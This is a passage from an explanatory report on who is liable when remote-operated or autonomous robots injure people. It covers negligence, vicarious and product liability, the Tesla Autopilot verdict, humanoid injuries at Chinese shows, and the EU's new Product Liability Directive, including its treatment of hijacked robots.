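Having one worker supervise 20 robots also fails as meaningful human control, because the worker knows that others will hold them responsible but can't act on what they know in time. Matthias observed that constant expert supervision can defeat the purpose of a machine, since anyone who could afford an expert for each machine wouldn't need the machines. He took this as a sign that nobody is in control. But somebody chose to give one worker 20 robots, probably to save money, and could have reasoned as Matthias did about the cost of supervision. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that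 when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who had earlier control and expected to benefit. That points to the company rather than the worker.

Alarms would direct the worker's attention, but the worker would then depend on the software to notice the danger. If the only sensible response to an alarm is to stop the robot, the robot should stop itself. It would be better to have the worker answer questions while the robot stands still. It would then be fair to blame them for a careless answer.

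### The four causes of the fall

Blame and the duty to explain fall on different people depending on what caused the care-home fall.

| Cause | Who may deserve blame | Who owes an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's mistake | The worker, if careless; the employer, if poor training or overwork made the mistake likely | Worker and employer |
| Software's choice | The maker or the home, if either ignored a foreseeable danger; otherwise nobody | Maker and home |
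| Failed part | Whoever skipped a test or repair; otherwise nobody | Maker and whoever maintained the robot |
| Intruder's command | The intruder, and anyone who carelessly left the channel open | Intruder, maker and home |

Compensation isn't in the table because the resident needs it whoever is to blame. Insurance can provide it even when nobody is at fault, and the law sometimes requires operators or makers to pay without proof of fault.

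The responsibility gap could arise only in the second row. The third row makes it look less strange, because a joint sensor can break despite good design and maintenance, and people accept that nobody is to blame. The invented record doesn't contain a gap, because the robot walked under a fixed rule for lost connections rather than one it had learned. Its engineers could easily have foreseen that Wi-Fi sometimes fails while a robot is holding something out to a resident.

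If an intruder caused the fall and nobody ever identifies them, there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the intruder had control and foresight and is fully to blame. But the family can't get an explanation from the intruder, and no court can punish the intruder. Sparrow would still see a serious problem, since he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to identify those responsible. An easily hijacked weapon with no command record would fail his test even if it contained no AI.

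The intruder's guilt doesn't excuse anyone else, a point Kiener makes about wrongdoers in general, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. If researchers warned a maker about using one key for all its robots and it kept doing so, it is to blame for that carelessness, though not for an assault. If a maker took every reasonable precaution and an intruder exploited an unknown flaw, the maker isn't to blame, but it still owes the family an explanation.

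The worker whose account the intruder used is most at risk of being blamed unfairly, because the log shows the worker's name instead of the intruder's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a driver may not be responsible for a crash if somebody secretly tampered with the brakes. A worker whose key was stolen despite proper care deserves the same excuse.

### Robots as legal persons

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. This status might help when no owner is available. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes AI agents that keep running after their owners die, or whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies.

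Sparrow's objection to punishing machines applies to moral responsibility. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. If it did, we would have duties towards it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the opposite side. Legal personhood doesn't depend on who is right, because a company can own property and be sued even though it can't suffer.

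The practical objection is stronger, because a robot has only the money that somebody gives it. If a care-home robot had a fund of £20,000 and caused an injury costing £200,000, the resident would receive a tenth of the cost unless the law also allowed claims against the maker or the home. If the law does allow those claims, the robot's legal status adds little that compulsory insurance couldn't provide. A care-home robot also usually has an owner, since the home's managers bought or rented it.

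Personhood for robots would be especially unhelpful after a hijacking. The robot didn't choose to leave its command channel unsecured, and it can't explain why its maker did. If the robot's fund were the only source of compensation, the maker would also have less reason to secure the channel.

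## When an operator, owner or employer is liable

A resident hurt by a care-home robot can't claim compensation from the robot. Zheng Fei, a Chinese law professor, explains in the People's Daily article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) that Chinese law doesn't treat a robot as a party that can be liable, so any claim has to name a person or an organisation. That could be the maker, the remote worker, the worker's employer, or the home that owns or rents the robot. The last three are generally liable only if somebody was careless, whereas the maker can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) notes that American courts find it harder to tell these two kinds of liability apart when one company supplies a robot, monitors it and updates its software.

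### What counts as careless

In English and American law, the usual claim is for negligence, and the family has to prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The defendant had to take care not to injure the resident. Anyone who steers a 66 kg machine beside a frail person plainly does.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person in that role would have taken.
3. **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of result.
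4. **Damage.** The resident suffered a real loss. A near miss gives no right to compensation.

Inexperience does not excuse a breach. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal judged a learner driver by the standard of a competent one. By the same reasoning, a remote worker who is new to the headset owes residents the same care as a trained operator, and an employer who doubts that the worker can meet that standard shouldn't yet let them operate a robot near residents.

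The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for breach in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost, $B$, is less than the harm it would prevent on average:

$$B < P \times L$$

$P$ is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose having a carer in the room during remote sessions costs the home £3,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious fall from 4 to 1 per cent. If such a fall costs £200,000, the precaution saves 0.03 × £200,000 = £6,000 a year on average, so the home is careless to skip it. Courts rarely have such exact figures and treat the formula as a guide. For new kinds of robot, nobody yet has enough accident data to estimate $P$.

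In the invented record of the care-home fall, the worker did nothing careless, so a claim against them should fail. A claim against the home would be stronger if its staff knew that the Wi-Fi often dropped out in that room. The maker chose the rule for lost connections.

AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* asks whether an owner is liable after giving a robot a vague command, which under negligence law depends on what the owner could have foreseen. A nurse who asks for "some space around Mrs Jones" has no reason to expect the robot to pull away Mrs Jones's chair, particularly if the maker advertises that the robot understands ordinary speech. But if the robot did the same thing last week and the care home told nobody, the home has been careless.

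A hijacking makes a claim harder to win, because English courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had taken on responsibility for protecting the victim. A care home has done that for its residents, so they have a better claim than a passer-by would. The family must also show that the missing precaution would have kept this intruder out. If the home ignored a firmware update but the intruder used a stolen account, the missed update didn't cause the fall.

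### Paying for a worker's mistake

Few remote workers could pay compensation for a serious injury they caused. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm that its workers wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the remote worker carelessly misjudges the distance to the chair, the family can claim from the worker's employer.

The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors, so a company that hires remote operators by the hour may argue that they work for themselves. It also may not cover a worker who acts on a private grudge. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had leaked his colleagues' payroll data to harm the company. An employer might likewise avoid liability if a remote worker used a robot to attack somebody out of spite, although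 this might be harder if the employer had given that worker physical control over frail people.

If an intruder uses a worker's stolen account, vicarious liability doesn't apply, because no employee did anything wrong. The family would have to show that the employer itself was careless, for instance by leaving the account open after the worker's shift. The command record therefore affects both whom the family can sue and which claim it can bring.

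Vicarious liability also gives the family nothing if the software chose the movement, because software isn't an employee. *When the metal colleague gives a shove* (2026), by the insurer ERGO, describes an imaginary humanoid robot in a warehouse. It stumbles while reaching for a box, flails its arms to stay upright and shoves a colleague, and the box breaks the colleague's foot. If a human worker had done this carelessly, the employer would be liable. With the robot, a claimant has to look for an earlier human mistake, such as letting people work within its reach.

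Many legal scholars would avoid this search by making somebody pay for every harm that AI causes, even if nobody was careless, as the law already does for people who use dynamite. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying this rule to every case, though it accepts that the idea is tempting because it is hard to say in what sense a self-driving car could be negligent. The objection has some force for a care-home robot. If a fall would have happened with a careful human carer too, it isn't obvious why the home should pay only because it used a robot.

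### When the human only watches

A person who supervises software still has a duty of care, but a different one. They have to stay alert, respond to alarms and stop the robot when there is time, but they don't have to do what no reasonable person could. A worker who has to watch 20 robots in turn is bound to miss most dangers, so missing one is no evidence that the worker was careless. The employer's decision to give one person 20 robots is evidence that the employer was careless. Writing "monitor all robots at all times" in the worker's contract wouldn't change that.

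After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash and paid the compensation. These outcomes are consistent because criminal law punishes an individual's conduct, while a civil claim is about who should bear the loss.

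Care also includes deciding when not to rely on the software. An owner who uses a robot in conditions the maker has warned against, or lets untrained staff supervise it, may be careless even before anything goes wrong. The maker's part is harder to judge. If its advertising or the product's name suggests that the robot can operate unsupervised, the maker has encouraged the mistake of a user who stops paying attention.

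### The Miami verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault between such a user and a maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

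The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies that the jury valued their losses at about $129 million in all. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant:

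$$0.33 \times \$129\ \text{million} + \$200\ \text{million} \approx \$243\ \text{million}$$

The Legal 500 gives the verdict as $329 million, which appears to be the figure before the reduction to Tesla's share.

Unlike the grades that Du and Chen's program gives to causes, a jury's shares have to add up to 100 per cent. They reflect both how badly each party behaved and what it caused. Jurors don't have to explain their figures, so the verdict provides no formula for the next case.

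The victims argued that the car didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, had no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and didn't brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. Business groups supporting Tesla reply in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) that these safeguards weren't standard in 2019, that McGee was overriding the car's driver-assistance features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The groups represent manufacturers and insurers, which have an interest in limiting such awards.

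The point about the accelerator answers the claim about braking well, because drivers expect the car to respond when they press the pedal. It is less convincing for the other two safeguards. If Autopilot had not worked on that road, or had warned McGee as soon as he looked down, he might have left the phone on the floor. The technology for both already existed in Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver.

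Punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. The business groups complain that the punitive award is almost five times the compensation Tesla has to pay. But it is only about 1.6 times the victims' total losses, so the ratio looks extreme mainly because McGee bore most of the fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions Tesla's record of overstating what Autopilot could do and suggestions at the trial that the company had deleted crash data. A robot maker that loses or withholds a command record could face the same suspicion.

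Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The victims' side argued that Autopilot's marketing had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

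The victims' status as bystanders mattered a great deal. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. The school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury didn't blame Tesla. A care-home resident is usually a bystander, like Benavides Leon and Angulo, while someone who is hurt by their own home robot while ignoring its warnings is closer to McGee, the driver.

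### Injuries at Chinese robot shows

China has had several injuries involving humanoid robots, mostly at public performances. On 1 June 2026, a Unitree G1 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, when it turned and kicked a boy of about six in the stomach. 星島頭條's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), from Hong Kong's Sing Tao, quotes a parent who said that the boy was unharmed and that the police had dealt with the matter. The table below compares this case with three others from 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek)'s *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) and 法治日报 (Legal Daily)'s *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026).

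| Place and date | What the robot did | Protection for the audience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | Kicked a girl of five in the face; she lost four teeth | No barrier | Settlement with the parents, on private terms |
| Chengdu, February 2026 | Left its planned route and knocked over an elderly spectator | No barrier | Not reported |
| Linyi, March 2026 | Hit a boy during a martial-arts routine | Tape and repeated warnings; the boy had crossed the tape | Rental company paid all his medical costs |
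| Urumqi, June 2026 | Kicked a boy in the stomach | No barrier | Police handled it; no public finding of liability |

Nobody has suggested that an intruder was involved in any of these cases. In Xiangyang, the science museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls. The operator was still in training, and the family asked for proof of the operator's qualifications and training but never received it. Operators don't need a licence. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a former rental worker says quick learners can master a common model in an hour or two (胡, 2026).

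The Linyi case shows that careful operation has to start before the robot moves. A member of the rental trade told 法治日报 that the robot couldn't promptly break off its routine once it had received the command. If so, the operator may be unable to stop the robot in time when a child steps over the tape halfway through a kick. The operator therefore has a duty to keep people out of reach before starting the routine, and the organiser has a duty to provide a sturdier barrier than tape. One amusement-park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that his park assigns an operator and a safety officer to every show, and clears the crowd before any large movement. He also said that the industry has no common standard, so operators don't know which precautions would be enough.

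Chinese lawyers divide liability according to what went wrong:

- **The performer's employer.** Under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, an employer pays for harm that its staff cause while doing their jobs. Zhang Li, a law professor, told 法治日报 that a rental company that sends an operator with the robot is providing a service, so it usually bears the main liability for that operator's mistakes. It can recover the money from a worker who acted deliberately or with gross negligence.
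- **The venue or organiser.** Whoever runs a public place has a duty to keep visitors safe. Zhang would place the main liability here if the accident came from a slippery floor or a missing barrier. Where a rental company's operator made the mistake, the lawyer Luo Sikai told 胡, the venue has only a supplementary liability and can reclaim what it pays from the company.
- **The maker.** It is liable if a defect or an inadequate warning caused the injury. Luo thinks that Unitree would owe nothing in the Xiangyang case without evidence of a defect.

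Accidents often fit more than one of these descriptions. In Xiangyang, the operator misjudged the distance and there was no barrier, so a court might have divided the loss between the company and the museum. Ownership alone rarely makes someone liable. A customer who rents a robot without an operator becomes responsible for running it safely, and the rental company is liable only for its own failings, such as supplying a robot it knew to be faulty.

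In Urumqi, one organisation may have filled several of these roles. 林 reports in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任* that the boy's parent said the park's own manager was controlling the robot. If the parent is right, the park could be liable both as the manager's employer and as the venue. The local tourism department told reporters that the city's parks authority managed the site, and staff at that authority said the person in charge was busy and hung up. The park posted videos of a robot wearing a sign with an apology that put the blame on its kung fu master.

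In March 2024 a delivery robot, a simpler machine than a humanoid, knocked over a child under four who was running around a restaurant in Chaozhou, Guangdong, and cut the child's brow. The restaurant couldn't prove that it had done enough to keep customers safe, but the child's guardian had also been careless, so a court ordered the restaurant to pay half the loss. The Linyi company paid the full loss, although the boy had ignored a warning line. Rental companies often pay in full to avoid a dispute and keep their customers, so its payment doesn't show that the law is stricter for humanoids.

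Families also struggle to get evidence. The Urumqi parent said the park might have denied the incident if another visitor hadn't supplied evidence. A video can show that the robot kicked the boy, but not whether the manager chose that kick or started a routine that contained it. After a car crash, the Chinese traffic police issue a report that divides responsibility, and Luo points out that robot accidents have no equivalent. A September 2026 opinion from the Supreme People's Court should help a little, because it confirms that people in AI disputes can ask a court to obtain evidence they can't collect themselves, which could include the robot's logs.

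### An operator in another country

In all these cases, an operator or a business was at the scene. The Standard reports that Hong Kong barrister Albert Luk Wai-hung has warned that an anonymous person could control a robot dog from another country, which would make an investigation nearly impossible. The victim would have to identify the operator, persuade a court that it had jurisdiction, and collect any damages abroad.

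The problem is much smaller if the operator works for a known company. When a remote worker in Manila steers a robot in Hong Kong, the victim can claim from the employer if that company has a local office, assets or insurance. An intruder has no such employer, and a robot's owner may also let a relative or a stranger steer it through an app that keeps no reliable record of who is connected.

The owner is then the obvious person to seek compensation from. The Standard reports that a robot dog's owner may be liable in Hong Kong if it injures a passer-by, especially if the owner was controlling it. If somebody else was controlling it, the victim would normally have to show that the owner was careless in giving them access or failing to secure the robot. Under a rule in China's Civil Code that could apply here, a third party who causes harm is liable, but a venue that failed to protect its visitors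 has supplementary liability. A shopping centre that put on a show with an easily hijacked robot might therefore have to pay for some of the loss, even if nobody found the intruder.

Hong Kong's government says it has no specific law on the use of robots. *議員來稿．李廣宇｜機械人傷人誰擔責？*, by a member of its legislature, proposes a register of high-risk robots, minimum standards for their logs, and insurance that pays the victim before fault is decided. These measures would deal with Luk's problem better than a new offence for foreign operators, because the victim could be paid even if nobody found the operator. Nicholas Chan Hiu-fung, who represents the legal profession in the legislature, accepts that suing across borders is a major hurdle but warns against too much regulation.

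### Naming the responsible party in advance

Several places have already solved a version of this problem for cars by deciding before any accident who must answer for the vehicle.

| Place | When the software drives | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A company authorised in advance answers for how the car drives; the insurer pays victims first | A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems if nobody on board is in charge |
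| Germany | The vehicle's keeper pays without proof of fault, up to a limit | A remote driver counts as the driver |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system counts as the operator for traffic offences | The same rule applies whether or not anyone is in the vehicle |
| Florida | The driving system counts as the operator | A remote operator must be in the US and hold a US driving licence |
| California | Police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks traffic rules | Emergency crews must be able to speak to a remote operator through the car |

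The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the most complete system, although the government doesn't plan to have all of it in force until the second half of 2027. Someone at the controls while an authorised car drives itself generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but must take over when the car signals them to. Under a 2018 act, the insurer must compensate the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

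The 2024 act counts a car as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. If a remote worker is watching the road, ready to brake, the car is not self-driving under the act. This prevents a company from having a person do the safety work while claiming that the software is in charge. Remote driving needs separate rules. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, recommended licensing the companies that do it and protecting their drivers from blame for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection. It also recommended banning remote driving from overseas, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against the driver.

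**Germany.** Since December 2025, a five-year trial has allowed people to drive cars remotely in approved areas. The law treats the remote driver as an ordinary driver, who is liable for an injury unless they can show they weren't at fault. The keeper, usually the owner or the company that runs the vehicle, is liable even without fault, so the victim doesn't need to know who was steering. For autonomous vehicles, a 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres or switch the system off from a distance. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

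Most of the American states' rules are about traffic offences, and an injured person still has to rely on ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product. Florida's rule comes closest to Hong Kong's problem because it keeps remote operators within reach of American courts. It applies to people who engage or monitor a vehicle remotely. Waymo says its staff in the Philippines only respond to queries from the cars, so whether the rule covers them would depend on what counts as monitoring.

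None of these laws was written for a humanoid in a care home, and no equivalent law covers one. ScienceAlert's *Viral footage of robot headbutting woman raises safety questions* points out that nothing in the UK stops an owner from taking a robot dog to a busy park or a humanoid to a pub, and suggests a ban on controlling robots while drunk or distracted. In China, 胡 reports, a pilot scheme in Beijing requires safety staff and electronic fences at commercial robot shows. Hangzhou encourages makers to give each robot a code for tracing its history, but neither measure determines who is liable.

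A law for care-home robots could borrow from both European systems. It could make the company that runs the robot the first to pay, require it to carry insurance, and protect a remote worker from liability for movements that the software determined. Insurers aren't ready to offer this cover on a large scale. A Chinese lawyer and an insurance employee told 胡 that the cover is hard to price because there are few past claims and robots differ so much. China's first reported payout for such a robot was 5,976.87 yuan (roughly £600), in April 2026, after a rented one fell over.

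German law also has a rule for stolen cars that would suit hijacked robots. Someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place, but the keeper remains liable too if their carelessness made the use possible. Under such a rule, a care home that left a former worker's account open would have to pay for any harm an intruder caused through it. A home that had taken every reasonable precaution would not have to pay, and if nobody could find the intruder, the resident could seek compensation only from the maker.

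## When the maker is liable, including for a hijacked robot

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defect in its product, even if it took every care. If a care-home robot knocks a resident over, the family has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the fall. If the robot was hijacked, the manufacturer can argue that a criminal caused the fall.

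### Three American claims

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. The Legal 500 explains that the states generally allow three kinds of claim:

- **Manufacturing defect.** One robot departs from the maker's design, for example because somebody miswired a sensor.
- **Design defect.** The robot matches its design, but the design is unsafe. Some courts ask whether the robot was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether its risks outweigh its benefits, given that a safer design was feasible.
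- **Failure to warn.** The maker knew or should have known of a danger and didn't warn people adequately.

If a maker builds one key into every robot, as Unitree did, each robot matches its design, so the family would claim a design defect. Suppose separate keys for 10,000 robots would have cost $3 per robot and lowered the chance of a hijacking that injures somebody by 2 percentage points. If such an injury costs $5 million, then

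$$10{,}000 \times \$3 = \$30{,}000 \quad < \quad 0.02 \times \$5{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000.$$

The safer design costs less than the harm it prevents, so the shared key is probably a defect. The maker would dispute the 2 per cent figure, because nobody has good data on how often intruders hijack robots. A court that asks about consumer expectations doesn't need that figure. Most buyers don't know what a cryptographic key is, but they expect that strangers can't steer their robot.

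Software fits these claims less easily, because American courts have traditionally applied negligence rules to services. The Legal 500 reports that courts are increasingly willing to apply product liability to software, and cites a Los Angeles jury that found Meta liable in March 2026 over the design of its algorithm. The trend matters most to companies that supply only the AI model or cloud service, because a robot is clearly a product whatever software it runs.

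Liability is harder to determine when the robot keeps learning after the sale. A litigator writing for Mondaq asks what "design" a claimant can challenge if the robot's neural network has changed in the owner's home. One answer is the maker's decision, before the sale, to let the network change without adequate limits. To prove that this decision mattered, the family would need both the factory version of the model and the version running at the time of the fall.

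The same litigator thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring. The article describes 1X's NEO as 60 to 70 per cent autonomous, without explaining how this was measured, and raises the question of whether buyers know that a remote operator does the rest. Warnings are less useful against hijacking. Telling buyers in a leaflet that strangers may take over the robot wouldn't make it acceptable in a care home, where the residents would probably never see the leaflet.

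Under American law, too, a maker's liability depends mainly on the product's condition when it was sold. Many states require a maker to warn owners about dangers it discovers later, but a maker generally has no duty to repair or update a product it has already sold unless a regulator orders a recall. A maker that learns of a new danger might therefore meet its duty by emailing its customers. If the flaw was in the robot from the start, the family can still claim a design defect.

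### What changes in Europe

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules for products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. If a care home's robot went into service in 2025, the old rules will still apply to a fall it causes in 2030. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so the home can't use it to recover the cost of a broken robot.

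Software is a product under the Directive. A digital service also counts as part of the robot if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker supplies or approves it. A cloud relay for remote control would normally qualify. The Directive's recitals, which explain its articles and guide courts in applying them, give voice assistants as an example of such a service. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the recitals exclude internet access from these services, but add that a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its connection. This last point closely fits the invented care-home fall, in which the robot lost contact with the worker and went back to collecting cups.

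A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users, so a robot sold to care homes has to be safe around people who can't step out of its way. They must also consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the effects of any learning after the sale. According to the recitals, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Under this rule, the child's family in Matthias's example of the galloping robot pet could get compensation from the maker even if nobody is to blame.

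The biggest change is to liability for defects that arise after the sale. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Under the new rules, it can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update within its control. A product stays within the maker's control for as long as the maker is able to update it. Announcing the end of support may not end that control, because the maker may still be able to send updates.

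A maker can't exclude its liability by contract. If the maker is based outside the EU, as Unitree is, the family can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the robot may have to pay. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, the family can ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier. The shop becomes liable if it does neither within a month.

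### Getting the evidence

Most of the evidence about a robot is likely to be on its maker's servers. Under the Directive, a family can get a court order requiring the maker to disclose relevant evidence if it first shows that its claim is plausible, perhaps with a video and a medical report. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the court can require the maker to present its data in an understandable form. The EU's machinery regulation requires logs but makes them available only to national authorities, so a disclosure order is probably the family's best way to get them.

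The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker doesn't disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The recitals include a robot that lacks a log required by law.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the recitals, claimants needn't explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

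A robot that lunges at a resident when nobody has told it to move looks like an obvious malfunction. If the worker steered it into the resident, it didn't malfunction, and a maker with a trustworthy command record can show this. A maker without such a record may be unable to rebut the presumption, so makers have a financial reason to keep better records than the machinery regulation expressly requires.

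Germany goes further than the Directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers, software companies and safety authorities. This would help if a separate cloud company held the robot's logs. If a third party refuses, the court may penalise it, but the refusal doesn't create a presumption against the maker. The court can protect secrets such as source code by having an expert examine them in separate proceedings, where the other side sees them only through its lawyers.

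### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many will probably miss the deadline. At least five have passed their laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written about four months before the deadline, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Germany published its act on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament adopted one two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) undercounted in early November, listing only Hungary and Croatia.

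In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026)). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland's government says it will meet the deadline but hadn't published a draft by 4 December. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

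If a country misses the deadline, the family of somebody hurt by a new robot would have to rely on the old national law, because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive where they can, and the family might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The new national laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which makes the presumption easier to obtain. The Directive doesn't expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether the wording is valid.

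The United Kingdom is moving more slowly. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products, but does not expect to report until late 2027, according to the Legal 500 article *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Northern Ireland must follow the EU's rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but as of September, Eversheds Sutherland knew of no significant progress there.

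The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who claim that somebody was careless with an AI system. It would have given them better access to evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that the carelessness had caused the system's behaviour. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

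Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act regulates companies but doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. The withdrawal has a limited effect on claims involving robots, because the new product rules already cover defective software. It mainly affects claims that a care home or a remote worker's employer was careless, which still depend on each country's ordinary negligence law.

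### Does the intruder's crime free the maker?

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the robot's setup interface and makes it push a resident over. The maker could argue as follows:

1. The intruder's crime caused the injury.
2. A deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between an earlier fault and an injury.
3. The maker is therefore not liable for the flaw.

The first premise is true but incomplete. The crime and the flaw were both causes, because the resident wouldn't have fallen if either had been absent. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

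Some American decisions support it. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the makers of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1998, partly because the bombers' crime was an independent cause that the makers couldn't have been expected to foresee. The fertiliser had also worked as fertiliser should, and the bombers had to turn it into a bomb.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some victims' families sued Boeing, arguing that its cockpit doors were too weak to keep hijackers out. Boeing replied that the hijackers' crimes had broken the chain of causation. In 2003 a federal judge in New York let the claims go ahead, because a takeover of the cockpit was the very danger that Boeing should have foreseen. The judge didn't decide whether the doors were defective.

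A robot's authentication is more like the cockpit door than the fertiliser, because its purpose is to keep intruders out. American courts often follow the principle that someone else's crime doesn't free a careless party from liability if the risk of that crime is what made the party careless. Strangers have taken over Ecovacs vacuums and researchers have published working attacks on humanoids, so a maker can no longer say that nobody hijacks household robots. A maker that has received a report of the exact flaw can hardly call an attack unforeseeable.

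Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a maker's liability for a defective robot is not reduced when a third party's act also contributes to the harm. The 1985 directive contained the same rule, but the new recitals explicitly apply it to hacking, with the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

Suppose a resident's injury costs €1 million, and a jury would put 70 per cent of the fault on an intruder whom nobody can find and 30 per cent on the maker. In an American state where juries can assign fault to criminals and each party pays only its own share, the maker would owe the equivalent of €300,000. Under the Directive it would owe the full €1 million and could try to recover some of it from the intruder.

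The maker's better argument is that its robot wasn't defective. A successful attack doesn't always prove a defect, because the public isn't entitled to expect a robot that nobody can hijack. If an intruder uses threats to make the remote worker hand over the headset, even an excellent authentication system will accept the intruder's commands. The family has to show that the robot was less secure than people could reasonably expect, and the presumptions can help if they apply.

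There is a case for making the maker pay for somebody else's assault, even if that may still seem unfair. Unlike the resident, the maker chose how to secure the robot and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers through prices and insurance.

### Three hijackings

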